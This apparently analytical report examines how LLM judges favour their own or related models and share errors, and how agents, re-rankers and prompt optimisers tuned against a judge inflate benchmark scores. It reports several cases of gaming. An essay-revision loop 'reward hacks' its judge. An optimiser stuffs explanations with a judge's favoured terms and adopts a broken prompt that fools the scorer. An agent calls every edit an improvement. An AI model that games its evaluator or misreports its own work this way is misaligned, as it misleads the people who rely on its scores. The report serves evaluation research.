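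Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant effect. That share varied by task: around 1% on competition mathematics, 11% on programming, 17% on translation, 21% on instruction following and 32% on questions that test truthfulness. On MMLU, the excess also grew with the size of the judge, from 2.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Developers tend to choose large models as judges, so the overall average may understate the problem for them. Asking the judge to reason before it voted did not reliably help.

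The objection partly applies to the family studies too. Suppose Qwen models are weak on some kind of question. A Qwen judge that is close to guessing will vote for a bad Qwen answer nearly half the time, while a better judge would reject it. Awuni and colleagues would record the difference as a family lift, even if the Qwen judge were equally generous to bad answers from Llama. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out for self-preference, partly by limiting one comparison to requirements that GPT-5 and a similarly capable model had both failed. They report that self-preference shrank in some cases but never disappeared.

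The baseline may also remove too much. Roytburg and colleagues chose the substitute answers by whether they were wrong, and some may have come from models in the judge's own family. Subtracting the judge's votes for those answers would remove family preference along with judging error.

A judge's leniency toward its own responses can be real but too small to change a benchmark's conclusions. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade responses to 500 prompts about risks to children. The failure rates that each judge assigned showed no strong pattern of favouring its own family. A regression on 7,489 individual verdicts, which allowed for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, did find modest leniency. The odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response was its own. This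 hardly affected how the models compared, because the differences between them were much larger. The odds of an unacceptable verdict were 2.5 to 6 times as high for the other four models in the regression as for Claude Opus 4.6.

Roytburg and colleagues' result offers limited reassurance about metric coupling. Their baseline reclassifies most of the judge's votes for its own bad answers as votes for anyone's bad answers on questions that are hard for the judge, but the mistakes remain. If the same questions are hard for an inner judge and a benchmark evaluator, both may accept the same wrong answers, and an agent can benefit from that even without any preference. The size of that benefit depends on how often the two models are wrong together.

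### How often two models are wrong together

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. They used the published answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for open models, and of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Pairs of models picked the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, where random picking would produce 12.7%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would produce 33.3%.

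Part of that excess may come from the questions. Models with nothing else in common would often choose the same wrong option if it looked plausible, much as people do. Comparisons between pairs of models are therefore more informative. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could test only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points.

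On Helm, accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the models came from the same company. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5.0 points more often on Hugging Face. Two strong models from rival companies would therefore typically share more errors on Helm than two average models from one company.

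The same study shows how shared errors can look like family preference, even if the judge doesn't recognise or favour a related model's writing. The researchers used each judge's own answers as the key for marking other models. A wrong answer then counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, and each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

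Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and correct for accuracy instead. Their measure, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if they had the same accuracies but were otherwise independent, with wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose that two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or 65%, of them. If these two agree on 80%, then $\kappa$ is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a narrow choice counts for less than a confident one.

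Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges, given no answer key, marked free-text answers from many models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The relationship held across families as well as within them, so an evaluator from a different developer can still favour an agent whose errors resemble its own.

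Both studies found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. The models they tested are at least a year and a half old. If the trend has continued, today's strongest judges share more errors than the studies measured.

Answering questions isn't quite the same task as judging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine LLM judges on 1,000 items with known labels. The correlation between whether one judge was wrong and whether another was wrong averaged 0.391, and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 across pairs. At that average, nine judges provide only about as much independent information as

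$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

judges whose errors are unrelated. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A few of those may be mistakes in the labels, which would make the judges look more alike than they are.

Pombal and colleagues tested more cleanly whether judges from different families are lenient about the same things. They took requirements that every tested model had failed, so the right verdict was always "not met", and compared the verdicts of five judges from five families. Since the right verdict never varied, any agreement about which cases to pass had to come from shared error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench figure is more precise because it comes from 1,850 items, compared with only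 60 for IFEval.

### Shared errors through shared training

Company names are an imperfect guide to which models are related. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. By comparison, a Llama model and a version of it that can process images agreed on 97%.

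Models can also inherit preferences through reused parts and training data. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had twelve models caption 4,500 images and then score the captions, including their own. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model wrote, they found that all twelve favoured their own captions. Models built on Qwen tended to favour each other, though they came from different developers. LLaVA-1.5, an open image model, favoured two successors. One reused its training data and the component that links images to text, and the other learned partly from data generated by a model in the same line. Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which they could not explain because the developers disclose too little about training.

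*Preference Leakage* gives clearer evidence for the training-data route, because Li, Sun and colleagues chose which large model's answers each student was trained on and found that judges favoured their own students. Neither experiment tests whether a judge inherits its teacher's errors when scoring other models' work, though that seems likely for small judges trained on a large judge's scores.

### What the figures imply for $r$

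Of these studies, a hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to measuring $r$. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each score and correlated the remainders between models. For models of average accuracy, the correlation was 0.65 between models from different companies and 0.67 between models from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the correlation between models from different companies would be 0.74.

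These values are probably too high. Subtracting the same human rating from both scores puts any error in that rating into both remainders. If each judge's error has variance $e$ and the human rating's error has variance $v$, and the human error is unrelated to the judges', the measured correlation is

$$\frac{re+v}{e+v}.$$

With equally noisy humans and judges, so that $v=e$, a measured 0.65 corresponds to an $r$ of only about 0.3.

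The multiple-choice results can be put on a similar scale, where 0 is random agreement on wrong answers and 1 is complete agreement. The table shows Kim and colleagues' regression estimates for models of average accuracy, converted to this scale.

| Measurement | Across companies or families | Same company | Same company and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
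| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 0.40 | 0.44 | not tested |
| Kim and colleagues, résumés | 0.65 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Résumés, if human ratings are as noisy as the judges | 0.31 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Pombal and colleagues, requirements that all models failed | 0.15 to 0.31 | not tested | not tested |

The rows measure different things, so they give only a rough range. For judges from different families, the assumed 0.3 looks reasonable, though it may be too low for the strongest models. For an ordinary pair from one company, a value between 0.35 and 0.5 fits these figures better than 0.8. A value of 0.8 or more is plausible for very closely related models, such as the two Llama models, whose 97% agreement converts to 0.96.

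Most of these correlations compare errors across different questions, but selection depends on errors that distinguish drafts for the same task. Judges could share those errors more or less closely than the correlations suggest, and none of these studies measured them separately. The studies also used ordinary outputs, and optimisation may produce errors that are rare in such outputs.

In the earlier example, with 16 candidates and equal variance in quality and error, the Hugging Face estimates imply that an evaluator with the same developer and architecture as the inner judge ($r=0.47$) would inflate the score by 0.59, or 32% of the benchmark gain. An evaluator from an unrelated family ($r=0.31$) would inflate it by 0.39, or 24%. Changing families would remove about a third of the inflation, but only about 8% on the Helm estimates. The correlations between pairs of judges in *Nine Judges,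 Two Effective Votes* varied much more, from 0.16 to 0.60. A developer who wants an independent evaluator would therefore do better to measure how often its errors coincide with the inner judge's than to assume that one from another company is independent.

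## Search engines re-ranked by the model that grades them

Research on search engines has used human ratings to check what happens when a system selects results that a judge will score highly. Because a search engine only orders existing passages, a judge's preference for its own family's prose can hardly explain the result. Any coupling between the re-ranker and the evaluator has to come from similar mistakes about which passages answer a query.

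The main evidence comes from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its 2024 retrieval task, each system returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. A *relevance label* grades how well a passage answers a query, here from 0 to 3. *NDCG*, a common score for ranked lists, divides the label of the passage in position $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$, adds up the results, and divides by the highest total any ordering could reach, so a perfect list scores 1. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the share of system pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

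Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) introduced *UMBRELA* as an automatic substitute for expensive human labels. It is an open-source reproduction of a grader that Microsoft developed for Bing, and it prompts GPT-4o to label a passage for a given query. Its developers used it on the 2024 submissions and compared the resulting ranking of systems with the human assessors' ranking. The tau was 0.89, which means the two rankings disagreed on about one pair of systems in eighteen. The developers concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones.

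Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the correlation but reject the conclusion drawn from it. Very weak systems are easy to tell apart, so including them raises tau. Without the bottom 15 of the 75 systems, tau was 0.84. Among the 20 systems that people rated best, it was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Researchers need those comparisons to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, also found that LLM labels ranked top systems unfairly and produced many statistically significant differences where human labels showed none.

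### A submission that ranked passages by asking GPT-4o

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered uwc1, a system that used an LLM judge to order its results, in the 2024 task. The team ran each query through several search methods, both as written and with a short GPT-4o answer added, then pooled the top 20 passages from each of the 15 resulting lists. GPT-4o graded the pooled passages on a four-point scale and compared the best of them in pairs. The team sorted the final list by the pairwise results, then by grade, and broke remaining ties with a merged ranking of the 15 lists. The system ranked 5th when scored by UMBRELA and 28th when scored by the human assessors.

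The team took its grading prompt from an earlier paper instead of using UMBRELA's, so the inner judge and the benchmark evaluator shared a model, GPT-4o, but not their instructions. A developer can easily end up in that position by choosing a popular model.

Clarke and Dietz describe uwc1 as a deliberate attempt to subvert automatic grading. *Monster Ranking*, the team's own account for TREC by Clarke, Huo and Arabzadeh, instead presents it as an attempt to find the best possible ranking regardless of cost. Each query took about twelve minutes and cost about a dollar. They suggest only that uwc1 may have done better under LLM grading because it contained an LLM grader. If the team was only trying to rank well, the result is more worrying, because it would have received an inflated score by accident.

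It is harder to say how much of the fall GPT-4o's judgments caused. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, and the comparison has no baseline. The team also submitted the merged ranking without GPT-4o's judgments, as uwc0. Its ranks under both graders would show how far the judgments moved the system under each one, but neither paper gives them.

Another of the team's submissions, uwc2, does have a baseline, and its gain over that baseline was real. GPT-4o graded the top 25 passages in a ranking supplied by the organisers, and the team re-sorted them by grade. This moved the ranking from 9th to 4th place with the human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. GPT-4o was again both inner judge and evaluator, with different prompts. A plausible reason for the different outcome is that uwc1 optimised harder against its judge, choosing from as many as 300 passages per query, while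 uwc2 only reordered 25. The pairwise step in uwc1 may also have contributed, because it preferred the longer passage when GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers about a pair, and the longer passage may not have been the better one.

### Re-ranking all the submissions with UMBRELA's labels

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would have happened if every team had used the official grader, UMBRELA, as its inner judge. They sorted each system's passages by the labels UMBRELA had produced for the evaluation, keeping the original order for ties. They scored the new lists twice, once with the same UMBRELA labels and once with the human labels.

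An invented query with four passages shows what this does to the two scores.

| Passage, in original order | UMBRELA's label | Human label | Position after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Under the human labels, NDCG rises from 0.68 to 0.82, because the excellent passage D moves up from last place and the useless passage B drops to the bottom. Under UMBRELA's labels it rises from 0.71 to 1.00, because the list now exactly matches the order of those labels. About half of that rise is inflation from passage C, which UMBRELA overrates. A better search engine would put D first, but that list would score at most 0.92 under UMBRELA's labels. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) objects more generally that an LLM that writes the labels sets a ceiling on measured performance, so a system that judges relevance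 better than the LLM loses points for it.

In the simulation, re-ranking with UMBRELA also produced both real gains and inflated scores. It consistently improved the systems' scores under human labels, so a developer who cared only about users would have good reason to do it. But twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 when graded by UMBRELA and between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

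That gap of at least 0.23 is not a clean measure of inflation, because UMBRELA is more lenient than the human assessors. One of the systems as originally submitted, an outlier, had already scored 0.81 with UMBRELA and 0.63 with people. The simulation shows that a system can get a near-perfect score from UMBRELA and a middling one from people, but the inflation can't be calculated because Clarke and Dietz don't state how much the twelve systems' scores rose on either scale.

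They also report how well the two graders agreed on the order of the systems.

| Systems compared | Tau as submitted | Tau after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The negative tau for the top five is the most striking figure but the least informative, because five systems make only ten pairs. A tau of −0.40 means the graders disagreed on seven of them, and two unrelated rankings of five systems would agree that badly or worse about 24% of the time. The large fall in tau was across the top 60. In the top 20 and top 15, it fell by only 0.07, because agreement there was already poor.

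Part of that fall would occur even with an unbiased grader, because systems that share a final sorting step become more alike and so are harder to rank. The fall in agreement therefore isn't all evidence of coupling. The human ranking is also uncertain, because it rests on 27 queries and has no error bars, as Clarke and Dietz point out.

The simulation is also an extreme case, equivalent to $r=1$ in the two-judge model, because the same labels filled both roles. No team could have had those labels while preparing its 2024 submission, though anyone could have run UMBRELA. The labels for all 301 queries are now public in the TREC RAG Track's *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released*, so a developer testing a new system on this collection could tune it to them directly. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Insider Knowledge*. They modified a system that writes answers from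 retrieved passages to target an LLM judge, and found that it could reach near-perfect scores when the judge's prompt or its list of expected facts leaked or was predictable.

### Different models in the two roles

The submitted systems could provide a small test of whether the inner judge and the evaluator have to be the same model for scores to be inflated. TREC's list of 2024 runs includes one that GPT-4o re-ranked and one that Gemini re-ranked, and UMBRELA's scores could be compared with human scores on both. But the two runs used different underlying search methods, so any difference would be hard to interpret. Two other studies held the search method fixed.

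In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had several language models re-rank the top 100 passages that BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, had found for older TREC queries. Human assessors had labelled the passages in 2019 and 2020, and Gemini models labelled them again using UMBRELA's method. Gemini 1.5 Flash was both a re-ranker and a judge. Another re-ranker, RankT5, is a much smaller Google model trained specifically to rank. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's lead over RankT5 in NDCG for the top ten passages, calculated from the published scores.

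| Who labelled the passages | Lead on 2019 queries | Lead on 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (same model as the re-ranker) | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.030 | 0.028 |

Averaged over the two years, Gemini 1.5 Flash's lead was 0.040 larger when it graded itself than under the human labels. Its lead was about 0.02 larger when either of the other two Gemini models graded it, so using a different model from the same family removed roughly half of the excess. These differences are small and come from only 43 queries in one year and 54 in the other, but they could still change a paper's conclusion. Balog and colleagues report that, in both years, Gemini 1.5 Flash was significantly better than a re-ranker based on Google's FLAN-UL2 when Gemini 1.5 Pro graded them, while the human labels showed no significant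 difference.

For their main result, Balog and colleagues built an "oracle" ranking by sorting the passages by their human labels. On the 2019 queries, the oracle scored 0.892 with the human assessors, against 0.731 for RankT5. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, RankT5 scored higher, at 0.916 against 0.864 for the oracle. They describe this as a substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers, and such a bias would not require the ranker and the judge to be the same model.

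The reversal probably overstates the bias. The oracle uses the same human labels for ranking and grading, just as Clarke and Dietz's re-ranked systems use the same UMBRELA labels for both. A second group of assessors would disagree with the first about some passages and also score the oracle lower. Without the oracle and its deliberately damaged variants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered the other eight systems much as people did, with a tau of 0.86 on the 2019 queries and 0.79 on the 2020 queries.

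Balog and colleagues also tested whether the judge favored text written by its own model family. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite a sample of 4,000 passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewritten versions slightly lower labels, if anything. At least in this setting, the models seem to judge relevance similarly without the judge favoring its family's writing style.

All of these models came from Google. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight re-rankers with more varied origins: three sizes of monoT5, built on Google's T5; two of RankLLaMA, built on Meta's Llama 2; and three of Rank1, trained on reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Each re-ranked the same BM25 results. Meng and colleagues then used each re-ranker as a judge to grade all eight re-ranked lists and the original BM25 list.

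Every judge tended to give its highest scores to its own list and to those of its family. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each scored their own list highest and the other's second highest. The design almost guarantees that a judge will score its own list highly. A re-ranker sorts passages by a relevance score, and as a judge it counts a passage as relevant when that same score is high enough, so the passages it counts as relevant are already at the top of its own list. The high scores within a family are more informative, because the scoring method doesn't force two models of different sizes to agree.

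A judge can rank whole systems much as people do and still favor itself. When used as a judge, the smaller RankLLaMA ranked itself first, even though its ranking of the systems submitted to TREC in 2019 had a tau of 0.89 against the human ranking, the same figure that UMBRELA's developers cited in 2024.

Some of the bias also appeared between families. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's family second best and Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to plain BM25. They may have been right to place Rank1 below the other two families, since it also ranked below them under the human labels, but those labels placed it well above BM25. On the 2019 queries, for example, the Rank1 models scored about 0.40 to 0.42 on mean average precision, which measures how near the top the relevant passages are, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the other re-rankers and 0.25 for BM25. Models from different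 developers can evidently share enough errors for one to underrate a third party in the other's favour. One possible reason is that monoT5 and RankLLaMA both learned to output a relevance score directly, without Rank1's written reasoning. Meng and colleagues show the biases in scatter plots and give no average size for them, so we can't tell from their study how much smaller the effect is across families than within one.

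Their results also show a weakness in using human labels as the reference. Assessors label only some passages, mostly ones that earlier systems found, and an unlabelled passage normally counts as irrelevant. Between 15% and 19% of the passages in Rank1's top ten for the 2019 queries had no human label, compared with 2% to 5% for the other re-rankers. A new kind of system can therefore score too low on human labels made before it existed, and some of what looks like inflation in an LLM's scores may come from good passages that nobody had labelled.

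Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that human assessors, not UMBRELA, still judged relevance in the 2025 edition. The assessors used lists of subtopics that GPT-4.1 had drafted and people had reviewed. Automatic labelling became a separate task that teams could enter, and one entry, TREC's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025), took a majority vote over several versions of UMBRELA. Another proposed TREC track, Auto-Judge, would compare LLM judges with human assessors across several tasks and measure circularity.

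## Agents that revise their work with a judge while running

When an agent revises its work in a loop, the judge's scores and critiques influence what the agent writes next, whereas a judge in a re-ranking search engine affects only the order of existing passages. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any adaptation to the judge's preferences builds up in the draft, the conversation or the agent's instructions.

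Choosing which draft to keep can inflate an agent's score. An agent that writes a first draft and five revisions, then keeps the one its judge scores highest, is doing best-of-6 selection. Suppose that revising doesn't change quality, and that the judge's errors have variance 1 and are unrelated from one draft to the next. The judge will still score the chosen draft about 1.27 points above the average. Under the two-judge model, if the benchmark evaluator's errors correlate with the judge's at 0.47, the evaluator's scores would show a gain of 0.60 even though quality had not improved.

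The judge's critiques can also inflate the score by introducing new errors into later drafts, whereas selection can exploit only the errors that drafts already contain. If the critique of the heat-pump report includes a request for more citations, the agent will add them to the next draft, and the score will rise whether or not the sources support the text.

### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this loop on 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role, and a second set of runs used GPT-4 for both. The judge rated each essay out of ten for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people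 with a background in the humanities also rated each version on the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same run.

GPT-3.5's scores were close to the human ratings for the original essays but much higher for the edited ones. In the last round, the human ratings fell while GPT-3.5's scores stayed high. Human raters saw continued improvement only in conventions. For depth, detail and style, their ratings stopped rising after one round or fell near the end.

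Pan and colleagues call the judge inside the loop the online judge. They also ran an offline judge, using the same model and instructions. It received one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and did not influence later drafts. In the GPT-3.5 runs, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ratings.

The offline judge plays the same role as a benchmark evaluator that runs on the agent's own model. This should be the worst case for metric coupling, yet the offline judge's scores showed little of the online judge's inflation. The online judge's errors must have depended heavily on the conversation it was reading, which a benchmark evaluator normally doesn't see. This is somewhat reassuring about benchmark scores, but the evidence comes from one task, an old model and only five rounds of editing.

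Pan and colleagues let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds, and ran all four combinations on the 23 essays. When both roles saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores moved clearly away from the human ratings, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. These mixed settings included more history than the one where both roles saw a single round, so sharing the history evidently mattered more than its length.

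Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. A simpler explanation would be that the judge expects an essay to improve after seeing the author follow its advice. If so, a judge that saw three rounds should have given inflated scores however many the author saw, but the gap was not significant when the author saw only one. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because with 23 essays per setting, a moderate gap could easily fail to reach significance.

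GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human ratings, but by a smaller margin, and the human ratings were rising by the later rounds. A stronger model may be less prone to this kind of inflation, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The same model was always both author and judge, so the experiment can't show whether a judge from another family would have inflated the scores less.

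### Matching the judge's vocabulary

A judge's preferences can also end up in an agent's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that review contracts and code, and an optimiser that rewrites their prompts and keeps the highest-scoring versions. In the compliance tests, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke a policy, mark the offending text and explain the problem. Fixed rules compared the first two answers with human reviewers' decisions, and an LLM judge decided whether the agent's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

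The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the developers must have calculated them on different numbers of cases, each from a single run. No compliance test set had more than 19 cases, and in a set that small, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% is possible only with 5, 10 or 15 cases. The rise is still too large to be explained by one or two lucky cases, since re-running an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case.

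Every agent, judge and optimiser in the system used one of two models from the same family, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a shared family. The inner judge also produced the reported score, and no outside judge regraded the explanations. A judge from another family might have passed them too, particularly if the human reviewers' explanations used the same standard terms. To find out, the developers would have to run the same optimiser with judges from different vendors.

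The developers held back some cases from the optimiser. On their largest test set, 100 contract-editing tasks, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones. They take the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalises. The gains are fair evidence that the optimiser didn't memorise the training cases, but an LLM judge marked both groups, so comparing them doesn't expose the judge's systematic mistakes.

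In another loop, the optimiser exploited the scoring software. Its task was to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to reference scores on a five-point scale, and it replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could not read the judge's new output, so it silently entered a 3 for every score. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's scores were. The system therefore adopted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the problem.

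The developers later added an LLM reviewer that read each proposed prompt change before the system tested it. Over roughly fifty rounds, the reviewer approved six changes that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. It could not tell from the text of a change how the agent would behave afterwards.

### Judges that cannot see the outcome

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* tests that weakness. An agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. After each edit, a simulation counted how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. Network isolation kept the agent from reaching the simulation. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit: the agent's own verdict, a stronger model's verdict, and the change in simulated sign-ups. They tested each method in three runs of six cycles, for a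 total of 18 edits for each method.

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 30 of them either didn't help or did harm. The table shows the results for each arrangement, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| What decided whether to keep an edit | Unhelpful edits accepted | Real improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the peak | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
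| The agent's own verdict | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three arrangements started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups and made large gains at first, because the original pages had obvious faults. When the agent relied on its own verdict, it then accepted a series of harmful edits. In one run, removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear sign-up button raised the count from 33 to 104, but three more edits, including a customer testimonial, lowered it to 91. The bottom row has no errors because that arrangement kept an edit only when the count rose.

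The stronger judge accepted 40% of the unhelpful edits and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Both rates are very imprecise. The 40% is four edits out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the edits within a run were not independent. Each arrangement also produced its own sequence of edits, so the agent's verdicts and the judge's never covered the same edits.

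The judge read the full text of the pages, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, and its prompt included a warning that decorative additions could put users off. It still accepted a restyled page header that reduced sign-ups by 23 and rejected rewrites that increased them by 15 and 16. When the researchers replaced the sign-up goal with five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text, the same judge made no mistakes. The agent still accepted everything when it judged its own work.

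This suggests that metric coupling can arise when two judges make the same error because neither has the relevant facts. A benchmark evaluator from another family, given the same pages, would have no more information about the sign-ups than the inner judge did, and it might well favor the same web design conventions. Using another developer's model would then do little to reduce the inflation. The study doesn't test this, because it had no second judge and does not name its models.

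The simulation also determined how often the judge was counted as wrong. It predicted sign-ups from four features: a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. Adding a testimonial could therefore only lower predicted sign-ups, by making the page longer, though it might persuade real visitors. One of the judge's three false rejections was of an edit that removed email verification. The edit raised predicted sign-ups by seven, but the judge objected that it would bring in unverified sign-ups, and a business might share that concern.

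### Automated revision of research papers

An AI that writes or revises papers is a closer match to the agents in this report's opening example, because a second AI reviewer can serve as the benchmark evaluator. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated several rounds of peer review in which DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers and scored them out of ten. DeepSeek-V3, from the same developer, then used the reviews to revise papers that had averaged below 6. Some were conference submissions written by people, and the others came from an AI research agent that predicted its experimental results without running any experiments.

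One round of revision raised R1's average score from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 AI-written ones. Li and colleagues also had models from three other families score the AI-written papers before and after revision.

| Reviewer | Before revision | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, which guided the revision | 5.79 | 6.09 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | +0.19 |
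| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

Scores rose with two of the three outside families, and the average outside gain was about a third of R1's. Metric coupling could produce this pattern if Qwen3 and GPT-4o share some of R1's errors. So could a real but small improvement that R1 overscored. R1's own gain is probably also too large because the papers were selected for their low R1 scores. Some of those scores would have been low by chance and would have risen if R1 had scored the unchanged papers again. Li and colleagues attribute Gemini's flat score to its not having scored the papers low initially, but GPT-4o's and Qwen3's scores started at almost the same level and did rise.

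Human checks suggest that some of the improvement was real. Two co-authors compared the relevant paragraphs before and after revision and agreed that the text had improved on 81 of the reviewers' complaints. That is 42% to 47% of the complaints that rewriting could have fixed, depending on which of the paper's counts you use. This figure doesn't measure how much the papers improved as a whole.

Scores also rose when Li and colleagues had an LLM polish the wording of human-written papers, paragraph by paragraph, without changing the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score of one group of papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is not far below the 0.36 that human-written papers gained from a full revision guided by reviews.

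*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can also edit a paper's code and run new experiments. It revised 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had rejected 25 of them. The conference's reviews guided the first of five rounds, and the system's AI reviewer guided the other four. This reviewer saw the current version but no earlier drafts or scores, so it did not share a history with the author, unlike the judge in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

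The system's reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, an outside system whose reviews the agent never saw, rose by 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers improved and that the agent did not merely adapt to one reviewer.

The outside scores make it unlikely that the whole gain was specific to the system's own reviewer, but they can't rule out errors that both reviewers share, and they come without human ratings of the revised papers. Stanford Reviewer is not open-source and is available only through a website, so it is hard to establish how closely its model is related to that of the system's own reviewer. Both gains also use the best of five revisions. If all five were equally good, the highest score would still exceed the average by 1.16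 times the standard deviation of the reviewer's random error. With a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, that would add 0.35 points.

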